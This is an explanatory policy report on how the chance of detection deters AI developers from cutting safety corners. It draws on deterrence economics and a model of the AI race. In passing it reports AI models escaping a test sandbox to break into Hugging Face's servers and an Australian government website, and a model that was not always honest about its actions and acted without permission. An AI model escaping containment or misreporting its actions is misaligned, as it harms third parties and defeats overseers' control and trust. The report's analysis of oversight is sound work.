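# Detecting unsafe conduct by AI developers: how the chance of being found out affects the incentive to cut corners

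## What there is to detect, and who could detect it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some laws define them by the computing power used in training. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model.

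As part of its safety work, such a company tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. It also guards the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief could copy and run them. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks since a 2024 summit in Seoul (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). These set out which catastrophic dangers a company looks for and what it will do if it finds them.

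Safety work costs time, money and staff. A developer that does less of it can release sooner, and faces a penalty only if somebody finds out and can impose one, such as a fine or a lost contract. Cutting corners, or unsafe conduct, means skipping, shortening or misreporting safety work that a law, a promise or accepted practice calls for, in order to save time or money. "Accepted practice" is the least precise part of this definition, because the field is young and people disagree about what a careful developer does.

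### What cutting corners looks like

Testing comes between finishing a model and releasing it, so shortening the tests is an obvious way to save days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that examines what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to study the Astra model before release. It narrowed its study to fit and ended up with four days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 days. OpenAI had agreed to five, so whether this was cutting corners depends on how much weight one gives that standard.

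Security can also slip when a company rushes a release. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* reports that two OpenAI employees warned executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. By the employees' account, executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to keep the release on time, and added no protections. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes such concerns seriously. The problem may extend beyond OpenAI. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which AI companies kept their voluntary promises on model weight security less than any of their other voluntary promises.

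A developer can also break its own published policy. In August 2025 xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the case and xAI's defence that the threshold did not apply to a coding model.

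Developers use their best models inside the company, often before anyone outside knows the models exist, for jobs such as writing code and generating training data. This internal use is ordinary business, but it becomes unsafe conduct when the developer omits safeguards or assessments that it owes, or hides the use from someone with a right to know. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that most duties begin only when a company releases a system, so the rules give outsiders little help in detecting such conduct. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two researchers who have written papers with staff at the leading laboratories, told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that companies have often not applied safeguards to internal models.

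Finally, a report may be false or missing. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework that committed it to giving each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, found no tiers in the releases that followed. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did publish assessments under a different framework and says it is confident that it complied with the law. The Midas Project noticed the gap without inside access, but few of the other kinds of conduct described here can be detected that way.

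### Dangerous models, unsafe conduct and proof

Finding that a model is dangerous is different from finding that its developer behaved badly, though people often confuse the two. In September 2026 OpenAI found that its GPT-6.1 Astra model was not always honest about its actions and sometimes acted without permission. It cancelled the release, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). In making that decision, at least, OpenAI did what a careful developer should, even though the model was flawed.

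Conversely, a company might skip every test and release a model that turns out to be harmless. Its conduct was still unsafe, and no later test of the model would reveal it. This is why Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine a whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions.

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The break-in was enough to show that the models were dangerous, but not whether OpenAI had broken its own policy. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have reached the policy's "critical" level for hacking, which calls for stricter safeguards. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about this.

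Proving unsafe conduct is even harder, because an accuser seeking a penalty generally has to show what the developer did and which rule forbade it, and sometimes what the developer knew. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general alleges the company chose to test, in a flawed environment, models it knew to be dangerous. This claim about the developer's choices remains unproven.

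The rule itself may be unclear, too narrow or too weak. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its policy required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. The watchdog argued that, even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model (Fortune, 2026). Some kinds of corner-cutting also carry no penalty. The Californian clause in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework. Under that clause, the state can fine a developer for a rushed test only if the test fell short of the developer's framework or the developer misreported it. A company can also comply fully with a framework that requires too little. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party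 compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, therefore separate reviews of compliance from reviews of whether the framework is adequate.

Requiring strong proof protects careful developers from false alarms, which are findings of unsafe conduct against a developer that was safe. It also means that more real breaches go unpunished.

### The detection chain

Before a developer is penalised for unsafe conduct, the conduct must leave a trace, someone must look, recognise what they see and report it, and someone with power must act.

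Suppose, hypothetically, that each of the five links has an 80% chance of holding once the links before it have held. The chance that the whole chain holds is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.33, so about two in three breaches go unpunished even though every link looks dependable. This product is the chance of being caught (*q*), meaning the overall probability that someone discovers a given piece of unsafe conduct in time for a penalty to matter. Making one link certain to hold raises *q* only to 0.41. If one link's chance of holding falls to 0.1, *q* drops to 0.04, and perfecting the other four can raise it only to 0.1, so money spent on the strong links is mostly wasted until the weak one improves.

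The evidence is piecemeal, but it suggests problems at every step of detection. Anyone can notice a missing report, but internal use of a model may leave records only on the company's own servers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes external assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks as limited so far, partly because no standardised audits exist. Developers also miss incidents themselves. The New York Times reports that when OpenAI reviewed its records this autumn, it found cases of models reaching the internet without permission that it had not noticed at the time.

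Recognizing unsafe conduct depends on having a clear standard to compare it with. Stelling and colleagues found commitments so vague that a reader could not easily tell whether a company had kept them. Companies also change their commitments. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of companies' frameworks and found that companies did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes in their own accounts, or 30% on a more lenient count. Weakened commitments went unannounced more often than strengthened ones (70% against 52%). The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because a language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the texts independently. Still, an observer who relies on last year's version may accuse a company of breaking a promise it has quietly withdrawn, or may not notice the withdrawal.

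Reports then arrive late or not at all. According to The Korea Times, an OpenAI model got into an Australian government website in June 2026, but the company did not tell Australia until September, when it emailed a public mailbox. Homewood and colleagues write that staff may withhold information from reviewers because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or stand to gain from the release. Even a prompt report achieves little if it reaches only people who would rather not act, which the two OpenAI employees say happened to theirs.

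### Who might find out

Six groups could plausibly start or complete the chain, and they see very different things.

| Who | What they can normally see | What they normally miss |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Their own team's tests, messages and deadlines | Other teams' work and boardroom decisions |
| Auditors | Whatever the developer agrees to open: interviews, internal reports, logs | Whatever it holds back |
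| Regulators | Official filings and incident reports, and more once they investigate | Conduct that nobody files or reports |
| Rivals | Released models, publications, industry talk | Unreleased models and internal test results |
| Journalists | Public documents and what sources pass on | Anything no source will share |
| Customers | The product's behaviour and its published safety documents | How the developer tested and guarded it |

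The most revealing evidence is usually the most confidential. Homewood and colleagues rank the sources a reviewer might use, from public ones such as blog posts, through organisation charts and board minutes, to system logs and direct observation of staff. The charts and minutes show how a company intends to govern itself but may not show where practice differs from the plan. Brundage and colleagues note that published test results rarely give outsiders enough detail to judge whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, accept that details about internal models could help competitors or attackers, and propose giving the public summaries and giving regulators and trusted outsiders the rest.

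The people best placed to see unsafe conduct also tend to lack the power to punish it. Employees see the most but cannot fine anyone. Customers can take their money elsewhere but know little about how the developer worked. A regulator with legal powers can get some of the missing information by compelling evidence, as California's attorney general did when he subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). But by then the regulator already had a reason to look. In the Hugging Face case, that reason came from the victim, which spotted and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

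Unsafe conduct is more likely to be found out when several parties could discover it. If two separate chains each had a 33% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 55% of the time. But this calculation assumes the chains are independent, and they often share links. For example, a journalist may rely on the same frightened employee as the auditor, and both may need the same regulator to act.

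### Why cutting corners can pay

A developer's temptation to cut corners depends partly on what its rivals do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, can model this. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, includes one about two invented companies, OrionAI and NovaMind. Each must either enforce strict safeguards against misuse or quietly loosen them. OrionAI does best if it loosens its safeguards while NovaMind stays strict, because it picks up the profitable customers that NovaMind turns away. It does worst if it stays strict while NovaMind loosens. If both stay strict, both do fairly well.

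A payoff is what an outcome is worth to a player, counting revenue, risk and reputation. The table scores outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) and assumes that the outcome where both companies loosen is third best for each. Each cell lists OrionAI's payoff, then NovaMind's.

| | NovaMind safe | NovaMind unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **OrionAI safe** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **OrionAI unsafe** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

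If NovaMind is safe, OrionAI gets 4 by being unsafe and 3 by being safe. If NovaMind is unsafe, OrionAI gets 2 by being unsafe and 1 by being safe. Cutting corners is OrionAI's dominant choice, meaning that it is better whatever NovaMind does. NovaMind faces the same payoffs, so both cut corners and get 2 each. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company can gain by changing its own choice alone, even though each would get 3 if both were safe. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) find a similar problem in a model of a longer race and call the conditions that produce it the dilemma zone.

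Real developers describe this pressure. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher quotes its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explaining that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

The ranking in the table is an assumption, however, and a small change to it can change the outcome. Suppose that undercutting a safe rival were worth only 2.5, perhaps because staff would leave in protest. A developer that expected its rival to be safe would then prefer to be safe too. The table would have two equilibria, one with both companies safe and one with both unsafe, and good evidence that the rival was doing its safety work might be enough for the companies to settle on the better one.

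With the original numbers, such evidence does not help, because a developer that knows its rival is safe gains by cheating. The payoff from cheating has to fall. An expected penalty of more than one point would make safety the better choice whatever the rival did. If *q* is only 0.33, the penalty for developers that are caught has to be a little over three points.

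## When the risk of being caught is enough to deter

In the game between OrionAI and NovaMind, a company was sure to stay safe only if the penalty it expected was larger than what it gained by loosening its safeguards. The same comparison can be made in money. The gain from cutting corners, *G*, includes the salaries and computing time saved on safety work and the extra sales from an earlier release. The loss to a developer that gets caught, *L*, includes fines, lost contracts, departing staff and a lower share price.

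This section assumes a developer that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, so a one in ten chance of losing $100 million matters to it as much as a certain loss of $10 million. Many real companies obey rules that hardly anyone enforces, out of duty or to protect their reputation, but enforcement exists for the developers that these motives don't restrain.

### Two conditions

Suppose first that a developer keeps its gain even after someone catches it. It receives *G* for certain and pays *L* with probability *q*, so cutting corners is worth *G* − *qL* on average. Staying safe brings nothing extra. Deterrence therefore needs

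*qL* > *G*.

This condition applies to gains that nobody can take back. If a company skips a month of testing, releases first and signs up its rival's customers, a fine two years later does not return those customers to the rival.

Now suppose that a developer that gets caught also forfeits its gain, because a regulator blocks the release or a court makes the company hand over the profits. It keeps *G* with probability 1 − *q* and pays *L* with probability *q*, so cutting corners is worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*. That is below zero when

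*q* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

The table shows the chance of being caught that deterrence requires when the gain is $100 million.

| Penalty (*L*) | Developer keeps its gain | Developer forfeits its gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Impossible | Above 0.99 |
| $100 million | Impossible | Above 0.50 |
| $300 million | Above 0.33 | Above 0.25 |
| $1.9 billion | Above 0.053 | Above 0.05 |

A penalty of $1 million, the most that California's AI law allows for one violation, cannot meet the first condition, because *q* would have to be above 100 and a probability cannot exceed 1. Even a developer certain of being caught would be $99 million ahead after paying. If the developer also had to forfeit the gain, the same penalty could deter it, but only if detection were nearly certain (100/101, or about 0.99). With a penalty of $1.9 billion, a one in nineteen chance of being caught is enough, and forfeiture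 hardly changes that figure. Forfeiture is therefore most useful when penalties are low.

Forfeiture is rarely complete, though. A court may confiscate the revenue from an early release but leave the company with the money it saved on safety work. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) includes such a saving in a model of AI agents that can send each other misleading reports. The model's payoffs imply that deterrence requires *q*(*G* + *L*) to exceed *G* plus the extra cost of an honest report. (The paper's printed inequality reverses the two costs.) If the early release brings in $100 million and the developer also saves $20 million on tests, the $1 million penalty fails to deter even when detection is certain. After losing the revenue and paying the penalty, the developer is still $19 million better off than if it had done the tests.

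### Becker's case for rare, heavy penalties

Only the product *qL* matters in the first condition, so an authority can choose between frequent small penalties and rare large ones. To cancel a gain of $100 million, it needs a penalty of just over $200 million if it catches half of all offenders, $2 billion if it catches one in 20, and $20 billion if it catches one in 200. The expected penalty is the same in each case, but enforcement costs far less when penalties are rare and large, because catching one offender in 200 takes far fewer investigators than catching one in two.

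*Crime and Punishment*, a 1968 essay by the economist Gary Becker (reprinted as Becker, 1974), showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society loses least by pushing the probability of conviction close to zero and raising the penalty to match. Fines suit this plan well because they move money from the offender to everyone else at little cost, whereas prison hurts the prisoner and also costs the public money.

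The result depends on the company's attitude to risk. A company that dislikes risk fears a 1 in 200 chance of losing $20 billion more than an even chance of losing $200 million, so rare, heavy penalties deter it even better. A company that likes risk fears the rare, heavy penalty less, and a given percentage increase in *q* deters it more than the same increase in *L*. Becker cited estimates for seven serious crimes in which the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect than the punishment, and inferred that offenders on the whole liked risk. An AI developer might also behave as if it liked risk, because its shareholders can lose no more than they invested, while leading the field could earn them many times that.

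In Becker's model, the more harm an offence does, the higher both the chance of conviction and the penalty should usually be, so he did not recommend near-zero detection for every offence. He also saw that judges and juries may refuse to convict when penalties are very high. He noted that English law in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries prescribed death for many lesser crimes, but the courts seldom carried it out.

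### Where the trade breaks down

The plan assumes that an authority can raise *L* as far as it likes, but legislatures usually cap fines. For 2025, the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), announced maximum penalties of $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *When “Good” Corporate Governance Creates Incentives for Bad Behavior* reports that PG&E, a Californian utility, pleaded guilty to causing deaths in a fire and paid the maximum penalty of $3.4 million, less than $42,000 for each person who died. Once a fine has reached its cap, an authority can strengthen deterrence only by catching more offenders, and even that may not be enough if the gain is larger than the cap.

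A company also cannot pay more than it has. If a developer with $500 million in assets faces a $1.9 billion penalty, it can lose only $500 million, and the *q* needed to deter it rises from 0.053 to 0.2. The richest developers can pay very large fines, so this limit applies mainly to young companies that depend on investors' money. A company close to failure may ignore the penalty altogether, because it would go bankrupt anyway if the gamble failed.

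Delay reduces the effect of a fine as well. Suppose a fast-growing developer values a dollar now as much as $1.20 next year. A $1.9 billion fine that arrives after five years of litigation is then equivalent to $764 million today, and *q* has to be above 0.13 to deter it. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist who has reviewed the research on punishment, says scholars have given the speed of punishment far less attention than its certainty or severity, partly because speed is hard to measure. In *Deterrence*, he grants that, at least for fines, the offender always gains by paying late.

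A penalty also deters less when developers doubt that the authority will impose it. If a developer thinks there is a one in four chance that the government will impose a $1.9 billion penalty once it has proof, the expected penalty at that point is $475 million. Recent American policy has given companies grounds for such doubts. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs* (2026) describes a programme for financial crimes that federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced. Under it, a company that reports itself and cooperates faces no financial penalty, outside monitor or prosecution, even if the press has already exposed the misconduct. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in enforcing the law against bribery abroad. University of Strathclyde's *What happens when corruption becomes profitable?* (2026) summarises a study of that order, which suggests that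 corruption can become more attractive, and even profitable, once enforcement stops.

Leniency encourages companies to reveal misconduct that might have stayed hidden for years, which raises the chance of discovery, *q*. But if leniency halves the penalty, it has to double *q* to keep the expected penalty the same. A waiver that covers conduct that is already public removes the penalty while revealing little new misconduct.

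Even a large, certain penalty on a company may not reach the people who made the decision. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, model a company for which misconduct is profitable because deterrence is weak. They show that stock-based pay, and insurance that shields managers from liability, undermine penalties aimed at the company and at its managers. They also find that discounts for self-reporting or for having a compliance programme can increase the harm by making misconduct more profitable. These results are theoretical and do not establish how often this happens, but they fit the PG&E case, in which prosecutors charged no executive or employee over the fire.

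### Penalising safe developers

So far a safe developer has paid nothing. Suppose instead that an authority wrongly penalises a safe developer with probability *f*, the rate of false alarms. Staying safe is now worth −*fL*, and cutting corners is still worth *G* − *qL*. The developer stays safe if −*fL* is the larger, which gives

(*q* − *f*)*L* > *G*.

What deters is the gap between the two probabilities. A developer that expects a penalty either way might as well take the gain. With *G* at $100 million and *L* at $1.9 billion, a false alarm rate of 0.05 raises the required *q* from 0.053 to 0.103. If *q* and *f* are equal, no penalty of any size deters, because raising it makes safe and unsafe conduct more expensive by the same amount. (Where a guilty developer forfeits its gain and an innocent one pays only the penalty, the condition becomes *q* > (*G* + *fL*)/(*G* + *L*), and the required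 *q* in this example is 0.098.)

False alarms also weaken Becker's argument. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05, a $1.9 billion penalty costs a careful developer $95 million on average, almost as much as it could have gained by cutting corners. Raising the penalty to make up for poor detection raises that cost too. The careful developer may respond by leaving the market, or by keeping fewer records that an investigator could misread.

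Stricter monitoring can therefore backfire. If a regulator accepts weaker evidence, for example, *q* might rise from 0.30 to 0.50 and *f* from 0.01 to 0.25. The regulator would catch many more offenders, but the gap between *q* and *f* would shrink from 0.29 to 0.25, which would weaken deterrence. Better evidence, such as access to a developer's logs, can raise *q* without raising *f*.

If most developers are safe, even a low false alarm rate produces many wrong accusations. Suppose 10 companies out of 100 cut corners, *q* is 0.33 and *f* is 0.05. The regulator then penalises about three guilty companies and four or five innocent ones. Courts and the public would soon stop trusting its findings, and juries might become as reluctant to convict as Becker feared.

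### How much misconduct stays hidden

Nobody has measured *q* for AI developers. It is hard to measure for other companies because official records contain only the misconduct that someone discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) got around this problem by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large American public companies in 2001. The firm collapsed after the fraud at its client Enron came to light. Its other clients had to find new auditors, while journalists and investors who bet on falling share prices searched those companies for other scandals.

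The researchers looked at frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so the companies could not have known that extra scrutiny was coming. They assumed that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among those clients. Suppose, for illustration, that fraud was found at 30 in 1,000 former Andersen clients and 10 in 1,000 other companies. If both groups cheated equally often, ordinary scrutiny was finding only a third of the frauds.

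Their actual best estimate of the detection rate was also a third, or 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). It varied by kind of misconduct, from 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors detected to 0.52 for cases in which the US financial regulator issued an enforcement release. From the detection rate, they calculated that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year (95% interval 7% to 14%).

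The first assumption is fairly well supported. On eight measures of actual or likely fraud from 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients did no worse than other companies once the researchers allowed for differences such as size and industry. The second assumption is surely too strong, since some frauds must have escaped even the extra scrutiny, and other companies were also watched more closely after Enron. Both errors make detection look better than it was, so 0.33 is best read as an upper limit. Another weakness is that the cases are allegations settled out of court, so nobody proved intent.

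For a company that keeps its gain, the loss therefore has to be just over three times the gain, as it was for OrionAI and NovaMind. The multiple ranges from 2.2 to 4.2 across the confidence interval. It could well be higher for AI developers, because auditors of AI safety still lack standard methods, whereas accountants have had agreed rules for generations and knew what to look for. But there are only a few frontier developers, so regulators and journalists can watch each of them as closely as they watched Andersen's clients. AI companies are also in a boom now, and Dyck and colleagues point to earlier research in which companies began more frauds during booms, when monitoring was lighter and managers had more to gain from cheating.

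Markets respond differently to fraud and to unsafe AI development. Dyck and colleagues use an earlier estimate that a company loses 25% of its equity value when its fraud is revealed. For a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, that loss would be far larger than most fines. But a fraudulent company's shares fall partly because its profits were never real. A developer that rushed a safety test still has its product and customers, and its shares may fall little or not at all unless investors expect an accident or a lawsuit.

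### Watched and unwatched days

The chance of being caught may also vary from day to day, which a single value of *q* doesn't capture, and companies may know when it is low. Air pollution in the United States provides an unusually clear test. To save money, many official monitors of airborne particles run only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the calendar in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these monitors on days when they were on and off. Weather and traffic should not follow a six-day cycle, so a difference that follows the monitoring schedule suggests that polluters or officials are responding to it.

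The satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on other days, about the difference between a weekend and a weekday. There was no such gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared where a monitor that ran one day in six was permanently shut down. The 1.6% is an average, but the gap was over 7% when a county's recent readings were close to the legal limit and almost zero when its air had lately been good, so the gaming happened when a bad reading could have put the county over the limit.

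Penalties under this law fall mainly on places, so local governments have a motive to help. Zou found that on days when the monitors were running, officials in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less. The satellite cannot show which factory cut its output, but areas with many makers of wood products, which often run below full capacity and can presumably slow down for a day, were more likely to have large gaps.

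Later work supports this. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021; published in a journal in 2026) tested more than 1,300 monitors for signs that operators switched them off at convenient moments. It found clusters that fit this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

We can learn little about AI from the size of these effects, but the pattern probably carries over. A developer usually knows when an evaluator will arrive and which model will be tested, so it can add staff or switch on safeguards for the week, much as a sawmill can run slowly for a day. Monitoring the air every day cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for one day in six, which suggests that a regulator can close such a gap fairly cheaply. An AI inspector may also be able to check what happened on earlier days, which an air monitor cannot do, provided that the developer had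 to keep logs and did not alter them.

### What managers believe

Whether a developer cuts corners depends on its managers' estimate of the chance of being caught, which may be far from the true chance. Suppose the true chance, *q*, is 0.10 and the penalty is $1.9 billion. The expected penalty is then $190 million, which outweighs a $100 million gain from cutting corners. Managers who put the chance at 0.02 expect a penalty of only $38 million, so they cut corners. The regulator then has to punish conduct that the managers would have avoided if they had known the true chance.

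Workplace safety is a natural place to look for such mistakes because inspections are rare. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they regulated, according to *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017), an early draft of a study of publicity. Johnson suggests that many managers may hardly know the inspectors exist.

In 2009 OSHA began sending local newspapers and trade journals a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection passed a threshold, $40,000 in most regions. It did not announce the rule. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but its neighbours are more likely to read about it. Johnson (2020), *Regulation by Shaming*, used this similarity to separate the effect of publicity from that of the violation itself. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within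 about three miles had 73% fewer violations, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). There were also fewer injuries. By comparison, earlier research had found that an inspection reduces violations by up to 48% at the workplace inspected.

Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The paper's 2017 draft gave a deliberately cautious figure of at least 40, so the exact number is less certain than the finding that one press release can improve compliance as much as many inspections.

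Employers seem to have worried less about OSHA than about what their own workers would do with the news. Workplaces improved a good deal where labour unions were strong and not at all where they were weak. Johnson (2022), in slides also titled *Regulation by Shaming*, reported that the effect was larger in places with healthy local newspapers.

The figure of 210 does not apply to an industry with a handful of leading companies. The press releases influenced thousands of obscure workplaces whose managers had rarely thought about enforcement, whereas AI executives already read about one another's scandals in the national press. The finding about workers may be more relevant. Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace, so a developer that lost staff over news of unsafe conduct could suffer even if it were never fined. But a study of factories and building sites cannot show whether AI researchers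 would actually leave.

Publicity about violations also deters only as much as the penalties that follow. Johnson's draft cites a study by Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward, which found that an environmental inspection that ended in a fine substantially reduced violations across the state, while an inspection without a fine had no detectable effect. Claims Journal (2015) describes a similar result for workplaces, with strong evidence that citations and penalties reduce injuries but mixed evidence that the general threat of inspection works. An AI regulator that investigates often but never penalises anyone may teach developers that they can ignore it.

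### What inspections do to the companies inspected

Comparing inspected companies with others is usually misleading, because inspectors tend to visit the dangerous ones. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided this problem by studying inspections that California's regulator had assigned at random. The study matched 409 inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces later had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers, as Levine (2012) told the US Congress.

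Inspections in a larger federal programme had a similar effect. OSHA assigned some of its inspections at random among workplaces with unusually high injury rates. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, again a fall of 9%. It estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by choosing the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most injuries.

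More recent work disputes the claim that enforcement causes no job losses. Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, linked surprise OSHA inspections to confidential census records and found that high fines reduced employment and made a plant more likely to close, while low fines did the opposite. These effects could cancel out in an average close to zero, like the one in the 2012 study. A plant that closes after a fine is a poor model for a very rich AI developer, which could easily pay OSHA's largest fine many times over. But a government that relies on a few such developers might hesitate to impose a penalty large enough to hurt them, and the developers might count on that.

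These trials show how companies change after an inspector visits, not whether the risk of inspection deters companies that haven't been visited. An inspector may simply point out a missing guardrail that the owner is glad to fix. Workplace inspectors also look for known hazards, and researchers can count the injuries afterwards. Neither is true of catastrophic risks from AI, where harm may be very rare and a careless developer can go years without an accident. The 9% figure therefore should not be used to predict what inspecting AI developers would achieve.

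OSHA can visit only a small fraction of the workplaces it oversees, but an AI regulator overseeing a few frontier developers could visit every one of them each year. The inspection rate *i* would then be 1, and *q* would depend on the detection rate *d*, the chance that an inspector recognises unsafe conduct when it is present.

### Certainty and severity

Research on ordinary crime suggests that *q* and *L* are poor substitutes for each other. Nagin reviewed this research and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. *Five Things About Deterrence* (National Institute of Justice, 2016), a US government summary of his earlier work, calls the chance of being caught a "vastly more powerful deterrent" than the punishment.

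Some of the evidence on severity comes from sharp increases in criminal penalties. In Florida, penalties rise sharply when an offender turns 18 and moves to the adult courts, but researchers found no clear drop in offending at that age. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. California's "three strikes" law threatens people who already have two serious convictions with 25 years or more in prison. It reduced their arrests by about 20%, but according to the researchers it probably cost far more than it was worth.

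Nagin's explanation, unlike Becker's idea that criminals enjoy risk, is that people can lose their job and the respect of friends and family just by being arrested, however light the sentence. Something similar may hold for the managers of an AI company, who would have to explain themselves to colleagues and regulators as soon as misconduct came out. But the company itself has no friends or family whose respect it could lose, and its lawyers can calculate an expected fine much more calmly than a street criminal can weigh a likely sentence. Severe penalties may therefore deter companies more than they deter street criminals, but studies of individuals cannot confirm this.

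Nagin also makes clear that even a punishment that is certain deters little if it is trivial. In one experiment, courts collected unpaid fines very effectively by threatening a short jail term. Jail was almost certain for those who did not pay, but it was also unpleasant. Nagin reads the evidence as showing that extra punishment deters when sentences are short but adds almost no deterrence when they are already long.

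Fines for very rich developers mostly fall at the short end of that scale. If a developer keeps what it gained by cutting corners, the penalty first has to exceed that gain. Once it does, the research on crime gives reason to spend any additional money on catching more offenders rather than on imposing harsher penalties.

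## How the chance of being found out enters a model of the AI race

The deterrence conditions so far treat the gain from cutting corners, *G*, as fixed. In a race, the gain depends on what the rival does and how close the finish is. Han and colleagues, who described the dilemma zone, built a model that includes both factors and the chance of being found out. They used a model because there is little data on the AI race. The model's numbers are illustrative, so it can show which quantities matter and when, but not how likely any real developer is to cut corners.

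### The rules of the race

Two developers compete to reach a goal first, such as dominance of some field through AI. At a safe pace, reaching it takes *W* rounds. In each round, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs *c* and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe work avoids that cost and proceeds at a higher speed, *s*, so a developer that is always unsafe finishes in *W*/*s* rounds. If *W* is 100 and *s* is 1.5, it finishes in about 67 rounds instead of 100.

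In every round, customers spend a fixed amount, *b*, on the AI products available so far, and the two developers split it in proportion to their speed. The developer that finishes first also wins a prize, *B*, which they share if they tie.

A developer that works unsafely runs two risks. In each unsafe round, there is a probability *p_fo* that someone finds out, in which case customers reject the developer's product and the developer earns nothing that round. Over the whole race, there is also a probability *p_r* that a developer which is always unsafe suffers a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, including the prize. A developer that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk of disaster.

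In Han and colleagues' model, a developer's strategy can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer starts out safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round.

In the simulation, 100 developers race in pairs and learn by imitation rather than by working out their best strategy. A developer compares itself with another and copies its strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*βd*)), where *d* is how much more the other one earns per round and *β* sets how strongly earnings matter. With *β* at 0.1, a developer copies one that earns 10 more per round 73% of the time. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random. The researchers calculate how common each strategy is in the long run. Real decision-makers may behave differently, and other researchers have since run versions of the race with people and, in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026),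 with language models.

### A single round

Leave out the prize and the risk of disaster for now. A developer's payoff in one round is then as follows.

| Developer | Rival | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | *b*/2 − *c* |
| Safe | Unsafe | (1 − *p_fo*) × *b*/(*s* + 1) + *p_fo* × *b* − *c* |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − *p_fo*) × *sb*/(*s* + 1) |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − *p_fo*²) × *b*/2 |

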